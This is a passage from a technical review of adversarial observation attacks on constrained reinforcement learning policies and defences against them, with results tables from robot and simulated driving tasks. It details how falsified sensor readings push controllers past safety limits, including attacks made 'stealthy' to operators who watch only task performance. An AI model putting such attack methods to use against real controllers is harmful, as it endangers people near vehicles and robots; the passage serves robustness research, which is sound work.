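The maximum-cost attack uses a cost critic, which here estimates the future cost of a particular action. At each step, the attacker looks for the false observation that solves

$$\max_{\tilde{s}}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde{s})}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\tilde{s}-s\rVert \le \epsilon .$$

Here s is the true observation, s̃ is the false one, and Q_C is the critic's cost estimate. The policy chooses its action from s̃, but the critic estimates the cost of that action in the true situation s. The attacker finds s̃ by taking small gradient steps that raise the estimated cost, while staying within the budget. Liu and colleagues allowed up to 200 steps, but a few were usually enough and took less than 10 milliseconds. This is a white-box attack because it needs the policy's gradients and a critic for that policy.

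For example, if the car is driving just below the speed limit, the attacker might make its speed reading slightly too low. The policy then accelerates as it would at that lower speed, and the car goes over the limit.

The maximum-reward attack replaces the cost critic with a reward critic. Falsifying a policy's observations so that it earns more reward can make it unsafe. The policy still produces some action in each true situation, so with falsified observations it amounts to a different policy. If that policy earns more than the best permitted one, it is a tempting policy and must break the limit.

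The guarantee holds only if the original policy was optimal and the attack budget is large enough to raise its reward. An attack can raise a more cautious policy's reward without making it unsafe. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) gives an example from a simulated robot-hand task with six cooperating agents. Under the maximum-reward attack on one agent, the team's average reward rose from 619 to 636 and its cost stayed at zero.

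Attacks on ordinary reinforcement learning usually try to lower the reward, which can leave a constrained policy safe. If a car is rewarded for speed, the easiest way to lower its reward is to slow it down, which also keeps it under the speed limit. When Liu and colleagues minimised the reward in this task, the reward fell from 561 to 497 and the cost, which measures constraint violations, dropped to zero. In their three other tasks, the cost stayed at 1.2 or less. But this depends on the task, because an attack that made a car stop suddenly with traffic behind it could cause a crash.

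### Results on six robot tasks

Liu and colleagues ran their experiments in Bullet-Safety-Gym, where Car, Drone and Ant robots each performed two tasks. In Run, the robot earns reward for progress towards a distant target and incurs a cost when it leaves a corridor or exceeds a speed limit. In Circle, it earns reward for moving fast around a large circle and incurs a cost when it leaves a safe region narrower than the circle. The researchers trained policies with PPO and a PID multiplier, using 5 random seeds per task, and tested each policy for 50 episodes under each attack. The perturbation budget was 0.05 for Car and 0.025 for the other robots.

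Each cell in this table gives the average reward, then the average cost:

| Task | No attack | Random noise | Maximum-cost attack | Maximum-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 0.2 | 553 / 17 | 625 / 184 | 625 / 184 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 0.0 | 347 / 21 | 340 / 79 | 359 / 79 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 1.3 | 700 / 2.2 | 693 / 66 | 714 / 121 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 1.3 | 404 / 30 | 248 / 39 | 296 / 89 |
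| Drone-Circle | 707 / 4.6 | 659 / 14 | 153 / 24 | 122 / 20 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 / 4.5 | 184 / 4.9 | 186 / 67 | 232 / 81 |

Both attacks pushed the cost above its limit of 5 in every task. In Car-Run, reward mostly measures distance covered, so the 11 per cent rise suggests that the car drove only slightly faster. That was apparently enough to keep it above the speed limit for most of the episode. As in Safety Gym, the cost does not reflect how serious each violation was.

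Random noise also led to violations of the limit in four of the six tasks. Ordinary sensor errors might therefore do the same, although they may not resemble the uniform noise used in this test.

Liu and colleagues call an attack stealthy if it does not reduce the reward. They argue that an operator is likely to notice a car that fails to reach its destination, but not one that arrives early. In Car-Run, both attacks were stealthy by this definition. An independent speed check would still have caught the car, so the attacks were hidden only from an operator who monitored only task performance.

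In two of the Circle tasks, the attacks reduced the reward so much that they were not stealthy. The maximum-cost attack reduced it by 44 per cent in Car-Circle and 78 per cent in Drone-Circle, and even the maximum-reward attack reduced it by 34 and 83 per cent. A likely reason is that the critics estimate what happens if the policy receives one false observation and then continues undisturbed, whereas the attacker falsifies every observation. An action with a high estimated value may therefore put the robot in a position from which it cannot recover while the attack continues.

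The critic-based attacks weren't always the most harmful. An older method, the maximum-action-difference attack, picks the false observation that most changes the policy's action, without considering reward or cost. In Drone-Circle it produced a cost of 42, more than either critic-based attack. In Car-Run, however, it produced a cost of only 0.04, far below the 17 from random noise.

Other training algorithms have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues attacked policies trained with three other constrained methods on the two Car tasks, and all of them broke the limit. In Car-Run, the maximum-cost attack raised the cost to 27 for FOCOPS and 23 for CVPO. Before the attack, these policies had earned rewards of 509 and 530, compared with 561 for the PPO policy, so they had probably been driving further below the speed limit. For SAC-Lagrangian, which rewards some randomness in the choice of action,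 the cost reached between 42 and 168, depending on how strongly training encouraged randomness, but more randomness did not make the policy safer. In the same experiments, training under attack reduced the damage considerably.

### How much harm can a bounded attack do?

Liu and colleagues also derived limits on the harm from any attack within the budget. If the attacker falsifies a single observation, the increase in expected future cost is at most

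$$2L\epsilon\left(p_s C_m + \frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

L measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with its input. With L = 1 and ε = 0.05, a false observation can shift at most 5 per cent of the policy's probability between actions. The factor 2 is there because the proof counts both the probability removed and the probability added. C_m is the largest cost of one step, and p_s is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state next. The last term covers the rest of the episode and assumes that every later step could be unsafe.

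For a discount factor γ of 0.99, a maximum cost of 1 and a danger probability of 0.1, the bound is

$$2 \times 1 \times 0.05 \times (0.1 + 99) = 9.91 .$$

Nearly all of the bound comes from the 99. If the danger probability were zero, the bound would still be 9.9. At these values, keeping a safe distance from unsafe states hardly affects the bound, although Liu and colleagues take the p_s term as a reason to do so. A better estimate of recovery would lower the bound much more. If a designer could show that the undisturbed policy's expected future cost is at most 5 from every state it might reach, the same proof would give a bound of about 0.5.

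Let B be this one-step bound in the most dangerous state. If the attacker falsifies every observation in an episode, the result of Liu and colleagues limits the total cost to

$$\kappa + \frac{B}{1-\gamma}\left(1 + \frac{4\gamma L\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

With the same numbers, and 0.1 as the highest danger probability anywhere, B is 9.91 and the limit becomes

$$\kappa + 991 \times (1 + 19.8) \approx \kappa + 20{,}613 .$$

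The total discounted cost cannot exceed 100 at this discount factor, so the bound is too loose to be informative at these values. The 19.8 in the bracket accounts for the attacked robot drifting into situations that rarely occur under the undisturbed policy. Even without the bracket, dividing the one-step harm of 9.91 by 1 − γ gives 991, which is still far above 100. The one-step figure already accounts for damage over the rest of the episode, so the calculation counts much of the same damage again at every step.

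With L = 1, the bound drops below 100 only if the budget is below about 0.0025, a twentieth of the one used for Car. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.995, which makes the bound even looser. It exceeds 160,000, while the largest possible cost is 200. The formulas do establish that the harm approaches zero as the budget or the policy's sensitivity does. This supports training smoother policies, but it doesn't certify any of the policies in the table.

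Zhu and colleagues extended both bounds to teams of agents. Their one-step bound grows with the square of the number of agents under attack, so three attacked agents could do up to nine times as much harm as one. The measured harm grew more slowly. On the robot-hand task, their strongest attack against one of the four training algorithms added about 40 to the cost with one attacked agent, 60 with two and 64 with three.

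### Later attacks on constrained policies

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, repeated the basic experiment with ten random seeds. They trained policies with the same algorithm on Car and Ball robots and applied the maximum-cost attack. In Car-Run, the attack raised the cost from 0 to 282 and the reward from 814 to 882. In Car-Circle, it raised the cost from 0.2 to 26 and the reward from 175 to 197. The sharp fall in reward that Liu's group saw in Car-Circle therefore does not always occur in that task.

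Xu and colleagues also designed a time-linked attack, which limits how much the falsification may change from one step to the next, gradually relaxes that limit, and aims for both high cost and low reward. In Ball-Run, it raised the cost to 242, compared with 11 for the maximum-cost attack. In Car-Run, the maximum-cost attack was the stronger one, with a cost of 282 compared with 31 for the time-linked attack. A tester who used only one of these attacks would have missed most of the danger in one of the two tasks.

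The maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks search for the changes that maximize cost or reward, but they may fall well short of that maximum. Zhu and colleagues found attacks that beat both on teams of agents. Their method chooses the actions of all the attacked agents together and assumes that the other agents will try to compensate. Even this method sometimes did less damage with a larger budget than with a smaller one. A perfect attacker never would, because the larger budget permits every change that the smaller one permits.

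All these attacks need access to the policy's network. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't need this access. The attacker can read and alter the observations, and has 20 recordings of safe episodes and a simulator of the task. The attacker uses these to train three networks: one that separates the situations in the safe recordings from others, a substitute policy, and a model that predicts the next observation. The attacker then searches for a false observation that makes the substitute policy move towards situations unlike the safe ones, and passes it to the real policy.

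They tested the attack on policies that Liu's group had released. In Car-Run, with episodes of 300 steps, the attack raised the cost from 0.10 to 257 at a budget of 0.20. At a budget of 0.05, the cost reached only 1.9, and random noise did more harm. Across five environments with three budgets each, the attack did more damage than random noise in 12 of the 15 cases. In 7 cases it also beat both critic-based attacks, even though those had access to the policy's critics. In most cases, the attack worked about as well with recordings of a different policy for the same task.

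One of the five environments was a road map in the driving simulator MetaDrive. At the largest attack budget, the average reward fell only slightly, from 256.5 to 246.7, while the cost rose from 0.01 to 11.9. This cost counts only the time steps when the car drives faster than 10 kilometres per hour. Collisions and road departures end the episode but add no cost, so the result shows that the attack caused speeding but gives little information about crashes.

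Early endings can also make an attack look less harmful than it is. In Drone-Circle, Fan and colleagues found that the share of unsafe steps rose from 9 to 26 per cent as the budget grew from 0.01 to 0.20. Over the same range, the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4 to 94 per cent, and at the larger budgets the total cost fell because fewer steps were counted. This may partly explain why Drone-Circle has the lowest costs under attack in the table above.

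A policy that keeps a wider safety margin can withstand stronger attacks. In Car-Run, policies trained with FOCOPS drove more slowly and had zero cost at attack budgets up to 0.10, under both this attack and attacks that used the policies' gradients. At 0.20, their cost was between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the faster policy.

Fan and colleagues also tested a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. Its policy received 128 numbers that another network had extracted from the camera image, along with the robot's speed and turning rate. With a budget of 0.1 on these inputs, the attack drove the robot off the track in 17 of 19 runs. The robot never left the track in 5 runs with random noise of the same size or in 20 runs without an attack. A version of the maximum-cost attack succeeded in only 3 of 10 runs, because the critic's estimate hardly changed within the budget and the attack mostly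 made the robot slow down. The attacker altered the numbers inside the robot's software instead of trying to fool the camera, so the result applies when an intruder has already compromised the planner's perception software.

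## How can robust training and safety constraints be combined?

Since a policy that meets its cost limit with accurate observations can exceed it under attack, the natural remedy is to apply the limit to the cost under attack. Liu and colleagues write the combined problem as

$$\max_{\pi}\; V_r^{\pi\circ\nu} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi\circ\nu} \le \kappa \quad \text{for every attacker } \nu .$$

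The attacker ν is a rule that turns each true observation into a false one within the perturbation budget, and π∘ν is the policy acting on those false observations. V_r and V_c are the average discounted reward and cost of π∘ν. The cost limit must hold for every attacker, including the most harmful one. The formula doesn't specify which attacker determines the reward, and in training it is whichever attacker the program runs.

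The combined problem may have no solution. Suppose an attacker can change a measured distance by up to 3 metres, and a 20-metre gap in traffic is too short for a turn while a 25-metre gap is long enough. A planner that measures a gap of 22.5 metres can't distinguish the two cases, so it has to wait. If waiting is also dangerous, perhaps because the car is blocking a lane, there may be no policy that meets the safety limit.

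*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proves with a three-state example that, even without a cost limit, there may be no policy that is best in every state. In the example, the policy that is best without an attacker earns no reward once an attacker makes the states look like one another, while a policy that acts at random still earns some. Doing better in one state can mean doing worse in another. The formula above settles such trade-offs by averaging over starting states, but this may leave some states badly protected.

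### Adversarial training with a Lagrange multiplier

Liu and colleagues solve the problem approximately by running an attacker during constrained training. Their method, ADV-PPOL (adversarial PPO-Lagrangian), uses PPO with a PID multiplier, as their undefended policies do.

Each round starts with a batch of episodes in which the attacker falsifies every observation. The policy chooses an action from the false observation, the simulator applies that action to the true situation, and the program records the reward and cost. In Car-Run, a batch has 40,000 steps, or 200 episodes, and training lasts 100 rounds. The program then updates the policy and the multiplier as usual, except that it now uses the cost under attack to update the multiplier.

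Next, the program updates the attacker's reward and cost critics so that the false observations in the next round suit the updated policy. PPO itself doesn't need these critics.

Finally, the program raises the perturbation budget by a fixed amount each round until it reaches its maximum. For example, if the budget rises to 0.05 over 50 rounds, it would be 0.001 in the first round and 0.025 in the twenty-fifth. Training against a full-strength attacker from the start could stop the policy from exploring, and the policy might learn to be so cautious that it barely moves.

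Suppose a car's speed limit is 1.00 on the normalised scale and the attacker can lower the speed reading by 0.05. Under attack, an undefended policy that keeps the reading at 0.99 drives at 1.04, so every step is unsafe. The multiplier rises until the policy keeps the reading at 0.95 or below, and this safety margin keeps the true speed under attack at or below 1.00. The results in Car-Run are consistent with this. The ADV-PPOL policy earned a reward of 553 under the maximum-cost attack, close to the 561 that the undefended policy earned without an attack. Without an attack, the ADV-PPOL policy earned 506, and this lower reward is one drawback of robust training.

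The table gives the average cost under the maximum-cost attack, which ADV-PPOL also used in training. The cost limit is 5. Liu's group added the smoothness penalty, a method by Zhang and colleagues, to the same constrained algorithm.

| Task | No defence | Random noise in training | Smoothness penalty | ADV-PPOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 184 | 184 | 13.8 | 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 79 | 0.04 | 52 | 3.0 |
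| Ant-Run | 66 | 55 | 71 | 2.2 |
| Car-Circle | 39 | 71 | 126 | 1.4 |
| Drone-Circle | 24 | 13 | 73 | 0.9 |
| Ant-Circle | 67 | 36 | 76 | 1.9 |

ADV-PPOL was the only method that met the limit in all six tasks. Training with random noise gave no protection in Car-Run. It appears to have worked in Drone-Run, but the maximum-reward attack raised that policy's cost to 33. The policies that Liu and colleagues trained under the maximum-reward attack met the limit against that attack in five tasks, but had a cost of 6.6 in Drone-Run.

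The method also works with FOCOPS, a different constrained algorithm. Training FOCOPS policies against the maximum-cost attack reduced their cost under that attack from 27 to 0.45 in Car-Run and from 31 to 0.97 in Car-Circle.

A low cost can also mean that the robot has not learned its task. Liu and colleagues tried the smoothness penalty with their two attackers, and both versions had zero cost in Ant-Circle but earned a reward below 1, compared with 187 for the undefended policy. The version with the maximum-reward attacker also failed in Drone-Run, where it earned 0.3, and in Ant-Run, where it earned 114 instead of 703 and exceeded the cost limit even without an attack. They counted a policy as failed if it earned less than 30 per cent of the undefended policy's reward, and excluded failed policies when ranking the methods by safety.

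The proposed explanation for the failures is that the attacker and the penalty conflict. The maximum-reward attacker searches for false observations that lead to high-reward actions. The penalty then trains the policy to respond to those observations as it responds to the true, less rewarding ones. If a robot is standing still and the false observation shows it running, the policy learns to act when running as it would when standing still. ADV-PPOL has no such penalty.

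### What the guarantee requires

Liu and colleagues also state that if a policy's cost stays within the limit under the maximum-cost attacker, it stays within the limit under every attacker with the same budget. This follows because no other attacker can cause a higher cost. But the guarantee applies only if the attacker is the true worst one for the finished policy. Of all the rules for falsifying observations within the budget, it must use the one that gives that policy the highest average cost over whole episodes.

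The attacker used in training only approximates the worst-case attacker. Its gradient search can get stuck at a false observation that is more harmful than similar ones but not the most harmful within the attack budget, and its critic's estimate of future cost may be wrong.

Even with an accurate critic and a perfect search, the attacker could miss the worst attack, because the critic doesn't account for later attacks. Suppose false observation A causes one unsafe step immediately. False observation B causes none, but it brings the car close to a wall, where a second false observation would cause ten unsafe steps. Ignoring discounting, the critic estimates a cost of 1 for A and 0 for B, so the attacker picks A. The proof treats this attacker as the worst possible one, which would actually pick B.

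Finding the true worst attacker is impractical for a large network. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out that finding the worst false observations is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The number of possible action sequences also grows exponentially with episode length.

In Liu's Drone-Run results, the policy trained against the maximum-cost attack had a cost of 3.0 under that attack but 13.5 under the maximum-reward attack with the same budget, so the maximum-cost attack used in training was not the true worst case.

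Even if a tester had the true worst attacker, the guarantee would cover only the average cost, and only for the attack budget and environment tested. The maximum-reward attacker gives a weaker guarantee. If a policy meets the cost limit under the true maximum-reward attacker, no attacker within the budget can turn it into a tempting policy, one that earns more reward than the best safe policy. An attacker could still make it unsafe while lowering its reward.

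### Smoothness penalties

Before Liu's work, Zhang and colleagues had found that simple forms of adversarial training often made reinforcement learning unstable or gave little protection against strong attacks. ADV-PPOL's results don't necessarily contradict this, since it raises the budget gradually and Liu's group measured success mainly by cost. Zhang and colleagues instead penalised the policy for changing its action when the observation changed slightly. They justified the penalty with a bound on the reward that any attacker can take away:

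$$\max_s\big[V_\pi(s)-V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)\big] \;\le\; \alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\,\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big).$$

Here ν* is the attacker that lowers the reward most, and B(s) is the set of false observations within the budget. D_TV is the share of the policy's probability that moves between actions when the observation changes from s to ŝ. If this share is small everywhere, the attacker can lower the reward only slightly.

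Like Liu's bounds on cost, this bound is too loose to certify an ordinary policy. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant α is about 20,000, so the bound is informative only if a false observation shifts less than 0.5 per cent of the policy's probability to other actions.

During training, the policy acts on accurate observations. For each recorded observation, the program searches for the false observation that changes the policy's action most, and adds a penalty for the difference between the two actions. Zhang and colleagues measure this difference with the KL divergence, which is easier to compute than D_TV. If the policy draws its actions from a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation, the divergence is half the squared distance between the two average actions, measured in standard deviations. For a planner whose acceleration has a standard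 deviation of 0.2, shifting the average from 1.0 to 1.1 gives a penalty of 0.125, and shifting it to 1.4 gives a penalty of 2.

The penalty applies equally to all changes of action, whether or not they are dangerous. In Liu's experiments it reduced the cost in the Car-Run and Drone-Run tasks, but in the other four the cost was higher than with no defence. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the weakness with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Smoothness alone doesn't make an agent avoid that route, where even a small response to false observations can be fatal.

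RADIAL, the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, does take into account whether an action is good or bad. It first computes bounds on the network's output by passing intervals through each layer. Suppose a unit computes 2x − 3y, with x = 0.5 and y = 0.2. The normal output is 0.4. If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.05, the output lies between 0.15 and 0.65. The next layer receives this interval, and so on. The final interval contains every output the attacker could cause, but it is usually wider than the true range because the calculation lets every unit reach its extreme at once.

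For robots with continuous actions, RADIAL then trains the policy on the least favourable probabilities within these bounds. It uses the lowest probability an attacker could give an action that turned out better than average, and the highest for one that turned out worse. For example, if the policy takes a good action with probability 0.5 but an attacker might lower this to 0.3, the training loss uses 0.3. Training therefore favours policies that make the good action more likely even under attack. The designer combines this loss with the ordinary one, using a weight that sets the balance between performance with and without an attack.

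Oikarinen and colleagues compared RADIAL with Zhang's penalty on three simulated robots under the maximum-action-difference attack, using the attack budgets from RADIAL's training. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, RADIAL earned 4,475, compared with 3,264 for Zhang's penalty and 1,283 without a defence. The two defences were close on the one-legged Hopper, at 3,252 and 3,165. On HalfCheetah, Zhang's penalty did slightly better than RADIAL, earning 4,173 to 4,009. None of these tasks has a separate safety cost, so the results measure performance under attack rather than constraint satisfaction.

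### Robustness as a constraint

Both smoothness methods need a weight on the robust part of the loss, and the designer has to find it by trial. This is the same difficulty as choosing a fixed penalty for collisions. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a weight amounts to a Lagrange multiplier that never changes. They replace it with one that the program learns. The policy maximises its normal reward, J(π), subject to a limit on the loss under the worst attack:

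$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{wc}) \le \eta\,|J(\pi_k)| .$$

Here π^wc is the policy under the attacker that lowers its reward most, π_k is the policy before the current update, and η is the fraction of reward the designer is willing to lose. With a normal reward of 5,000 and η = 0.2, the constraint allows a loss of up to 1,000. If the estimated loss is higher, the multiplier rises and the policy update gives more weight to robustness.

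The program can't compute the true loss, so it uses an upper bound. Andam and colleagues derived several such bounds, including one for RADIAL and one for Liang's method. Zhang's smoothness term appears in all of them, which helps explain why adding it to other methods had improved their robustness.

But the bounds are very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, the smoothness bound meets a tolerance of 20 per cent only if false observations move at most 0.1 per cent of the policy's probability on average. The multiplier may therefore keep rising even when the true loss is acceptable. Andam and colleagues rescale the constraint's gradient to the same length as the reward's, so that the huge constant in the bound doesn't dominate the policy update. They also drop some terms from the bounds, so a policy can satisfy the simplified constraint and still break the original one.

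Each method was tested on each robot against 2,328 attackers, all trained against the finished policy. The table shows each method's lowest reward across three types of attack. In the rows with a fixed weight, RADIAL and Liang's method include Zhang's smoothness penalty.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness, fixed weight | 3,796 | 1,129 | 401 |
| Smoothness, as a constraint | 4,802 | 1,074 | 3,866 |
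| RADIAL, fixed weight | 4,614 | 1,054 | 3,977 |
| RADIAL, as a constraint | 3,728 | 1,487 | 4,644 |
| Liang's method, fixed weight | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 |
| Liang's method, as a constraint | 4,670 | 1,157 | 1,603 |

For each robot, a constrained version gave the best result, but the best version varied between robots. The constraint in the last row, unlike the others, requires the worst-case reward to improve with every update, and it worked poorly on Walker2d. The designer still has to choose the tolerance, η. Reducing RADIAL's tolerance on HalfCheetah from 20 to 10 per cent cut its reward under one type of attack from 4,680 to 888.

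This constraint limits lost reward, whereas Liu's limits unsafe events. A car could keep nearly all its reward under attack while breaking the speed limit, as Liu's undefended policies did. A planner would need a second constraint, with its own multiplier, to limit unsafe events under attack.

### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning needs its own training episodes. According to Liang and colleagues, alternating between training the policy and training such an attacker doubles the computation and the number of episodes. Their method, WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), estimates the worst outcome from episodes already collected with the policy.

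An ordinary critic learns from a simple relation, the Bellman equation: the future cost of an action is the cost of the current step plus the discounted future cost of the next action. WocaR changes the next action. It assumes that the attacker will choose the worst action that a false observation could make the policy take. WocaR applies this to reward, but the version for cost is easier to connect with a safety limit:

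$$\underline{Q}_c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'\in\Omega(s')}\underline{Q}_c(s',a')\Big].$$

Ω(s′) is the set of actions that the attacker can induce in the next situation s′. Suppose a car is 20 metres behind another, and the attacker can make the gap look like anything from 18 to 22 metres. If the policy would brake at 1 m/s² when the gap looks like 18 metres and accelerate at 0.5 m/s² when it looks like 22, and the attacker can induce every value in between, Ω runs from −1 to 0.5. If the worst future cost is 2 after braking and 12 after accelerating, the calculation uses 12. With γ = 0.99 and no cost in the current step, the estimate is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88.

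The right-hand side of the equation is called the worst-case Bellman operator. Applying it repeatedly to any initial estimate leads to the true worst-case cost, because each application multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, about 460 applications reduce the error to a hundredth of its initial size. This calculation accounts for further attacks at every later step, which the attacker in ADV-PPOL does not. It would therefore assign a high cost to bringing a car close to a wall if another false observation could then cause a collision.

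WocaR finds Ω from bounds on the network's output, as RADIAL does. The resulting set contains every action that the attacker could induce and perhaps some that it couldn't. The extra actions can only raise the estimate of worst-case cost, so they can only make the policy look less safe than it is. A weak attacker in training, by contrast, makes the policy look safer than it is. WocaR's estimate can still be too low, because a neural network learns it from a limited number of recorded steps.

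WocaR trains the policy to choose actions with a high worst-case reward as well as a high normal reward. It also adds a smoothness penalty, which is heavier in situations where the choice of action matters more. The penalty's weight is the difference in future reward between the best and worst actions. In the game Pong, for example, the weight is high when the ball is close to the paddle.

On Walker2d, WocaR earned 20 per cent more reward under the strongest attack than the best earlier method, and needed about half the training steps and time. The earlier method trained the robot against a learned attacker, and the robot learned to hop on one leg. With WocaR, it learned to lower its body, which Liang and colleagues regard as a more general defence.

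The two groups disagree about how much WocaR depends on its smoothness penalty. Liang and colleagues report that WocaR without the penalty still beat methods with learned attackers on Hopper. In Andam and colleagues' tests, WocaR's worst reward was lower without a smoothness penalty than with one, at 596 versus 1,151 on Hopper and −89 versus 4,397 on HalfCheetah. Their tests used many more attackers, which may have exposed weaknesses that the earlier tests missed.

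### TCRL

TCRL, by Xu and colleagues, applies WocaR's worst-case estimation to cost and adds it to constrained training. The multiplier depends on the estimated worst-case cost rather than the cost under a particular attacker. Xu and colleagues designed TCRL to resist attacks that build up over time, such as a light shining into a car's camera that slowly brightens until the car steers out of its lane.

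For their time-linked attack, with p_t as the falsification at step t, the limit on the change between steps is

$$\lVert p_t-p_{t-1}\rVert \le \bar\epsilon_t, \qquad \bar\epsilon_t=\bar\epsilon_{t-1}+\alpha\lVert p_{t-1}\rVert .$$

Suppose the limit on the change starts at 0.01, α is 0.1, and the total budget is 0.05. The attacker can falsify a number by 0.01 in the first step, 0.021 in the second and 0.034 in the third, and reaches the full budget in the fourth. The limit on the change never falls, and after about 20 steps at these settings it is high enough for the attacker to jump from one end of the budget to the other in a single step, so the falsification in one step no longer restricts the next.

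The paper's formulas for estimating the worst-case cost are inconsistent. The operator correctly takes a maximum over the actions that the attacker can induce, but the printed training loss and the proof in the appendix take a minimum. In the car-following example, the minimum would give an estimate of 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 instead of 11.88. A critic trained with the minimum would learn the cost if the attacker always induced the safest action available. TCRL takes another maximum when it computes the value for the constraint, but this would cover a harmful attack only at the current step.

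The minimum is correct in WocaR, where the worst case is the lowest reward, so Xu and colleagues may have carried it over by mistake. Their pseudocode selects the worst action, which suggests that the error is only in the printed loss. The formulas alone don't show which version produced the results. In the appendix, they also call the estimate a lower bound on the worst-case cost, although taking the maximum over too large a set of actions would give an upper bound.

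TCRL has two further constraints, each with its own multiplier. One limits how strongly rewards at different steps correlate, and the other limits sudden changes in how much recent rewards vary. They are meant to stop an attacker from learning the reward function from past rewards. However, the attacker in the experiments uses critics to choose its perturbations, so it isn't clear why less predictable rewards would hinder it.

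Xu and colleagues tested TCRL with their Ball and Car robots on the Run and Circle tasks. They compared it with an undefended policy, one trained with random noise, and ADV-PPOL trained against the maximum-cost attack. Each cell gives the average cost under the time-linked attack, then under the maximum-cost attack:

| Task | No defence | Random noise in training | ADV-PPOL | TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
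| Ball-Circle | 75 / 76 | 73 / 65 | 25 / 8.6 | 3.8 / 15.6 |
| Ball-Run | 242 / 11 | 140 / 141 | 29 / 4.6 | 1.6 / 6.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.7 / 26 | 38 / 41 | 2.8 / 2.7 | 2.4 / 7.6 |
| Car-Run | 31 / 282 | 35 / 59 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.2 / 0.7 |

TCRL had the lowest cost under the time-linked attack in every task, but it was much better than ADV-PPOL only on the Ball robot. Under the maximum-cost attack, ADV-PPOL was safer in all four tasks, and in three of them TCRL's cost exceeded 5, the limit in Liu's experiments.

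Xu and colleagues also removed parts of TCRL to see what each contributed. Without the worst-case cost estimate, the cost under the time-linked attack rose to between 4.8 and 27.6. Without the two constraints on rewards, the reward under attack fell by 51 to 155, while the cost fell to zero in two tasks and rose slightly in the other two. So the protection against unsafe behaviour came mainly from the cost estimate.

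TCRL earned between 6 and 18 per cent more reward under the time-linked attack than without an attack, which is hard to explain because the attack is meant to lower the reward. Xu and colleagues attribute this to TCRL's caution, which lowers its reward in normal conditions but helps it under attack. Alternatively, the attacker may have failed to find the changes that would have hurt this policy most. In Car-Run, TCRL earned a reward of 900 under the attack with almost no cost, whereas the only other policies to earn more than 865 in that task had costs of 59 and 282.

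## How much does this training help a simulated car under observation attacks?

Training under attack greatly reduces crashes in a simulated left turn across traffic. Against one attacker, a car trained with only a safety constraint completed 4.8 per cent of its turns, while a car trained under attack completed 87.2 per cent. Against another attacker, the figures were 48.2 and 95.6 per cent. However, both results come from one laboratory at Beijing Jiaotong University, which built both the attackers and the winning defences.

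### The left-turn test

The test is the left turn across traffic described earlier, at a junction without traffic lights in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. Each second, a new vehicle arrives with probability 0.5. The planner receives its list of 26 numbers about the car and its neighbours. It controls only the car's acceleration, between −7.6 and 7.6 metres per second squared, so it can avoid a collision only by changing speed.

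A turn succeeds if the car reaches the target lane within 30 steps without a collision, so a car can fail without crashing if it waits too long. Under one attack, a policy completed 3 per cent of its turns and crashed in 45 per cent, so it presumably ran out of time in the other 52 per cent.

In 2024, Fan and colleagues used this test to show that an attacker needs few false observations to cause a crash. Against a PPO policy, a trained attacker that falsified an average of 2.5 observations per turn caused a crash in 96 per cent of turns. An attacker that aimed for random accelerations falsified about 26 observations per turn and caused a crash in 46 per cent.

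### DARRL: attacks on one step at a time

In *Trustworthy autonomous driving via defense-aware robust reinforcement learning against worst-case observational perturbations*, He, Huang and Lv (2024) describe defence-aware robust reinforcement learning (DARRL), which trains a defender against an attacker that approximates the most harmful false observations. The defender maximises reward while keeping both the cost under attack and the change that the attack causes in the policy within set bounds. They tested the method in highway, on-ramp and intersection traffic.

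DARRL's attacker combines Bayesian optimisation with the fast gradient sign method (Fan et al., 2025). Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results of past trials and uses it to choose the next trial. The fast gradient sign method moves every input by the full budget in a single step, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient.

This attacker searches only for the most harmful false observation at the current step, so it can miss sequences of small changes that together cause a collision.

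### IGCARL: an attacker that plans ahead

In October 2025, Fan and colleagues published IGCARL (intelligent general-sum constrained adversarial reinforcement learning), which uses reinforcement learning to train the attacker too. At each step, the attacker picks a target acceleration, then uses the gradient search described earlier to look for a false observation that produces it.

The attacker earns a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Many earlier methods gave the attacker the negative of the car's reward, which makes training a zero-sum game. Such an attacker can earn a high reward just by slowing the car down. In a general-sum game, the two rewards need not cancel out.

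IGCARL's attacker can also learn to set up a crash several steps ahead because its critic, unlike those in ADV-PPOL, accounts for later attacks.

The car trains against this attacker under two constraints:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q^{adv}(o,\pi(o))\big]\le 0.01, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \pi(o)-\pi(o')\rVert^2\big]\le 0.01 .$$

Here o is the true observation, o′ is the false one, π(o) is the car's action, and Q^adv is the attacker's critic.

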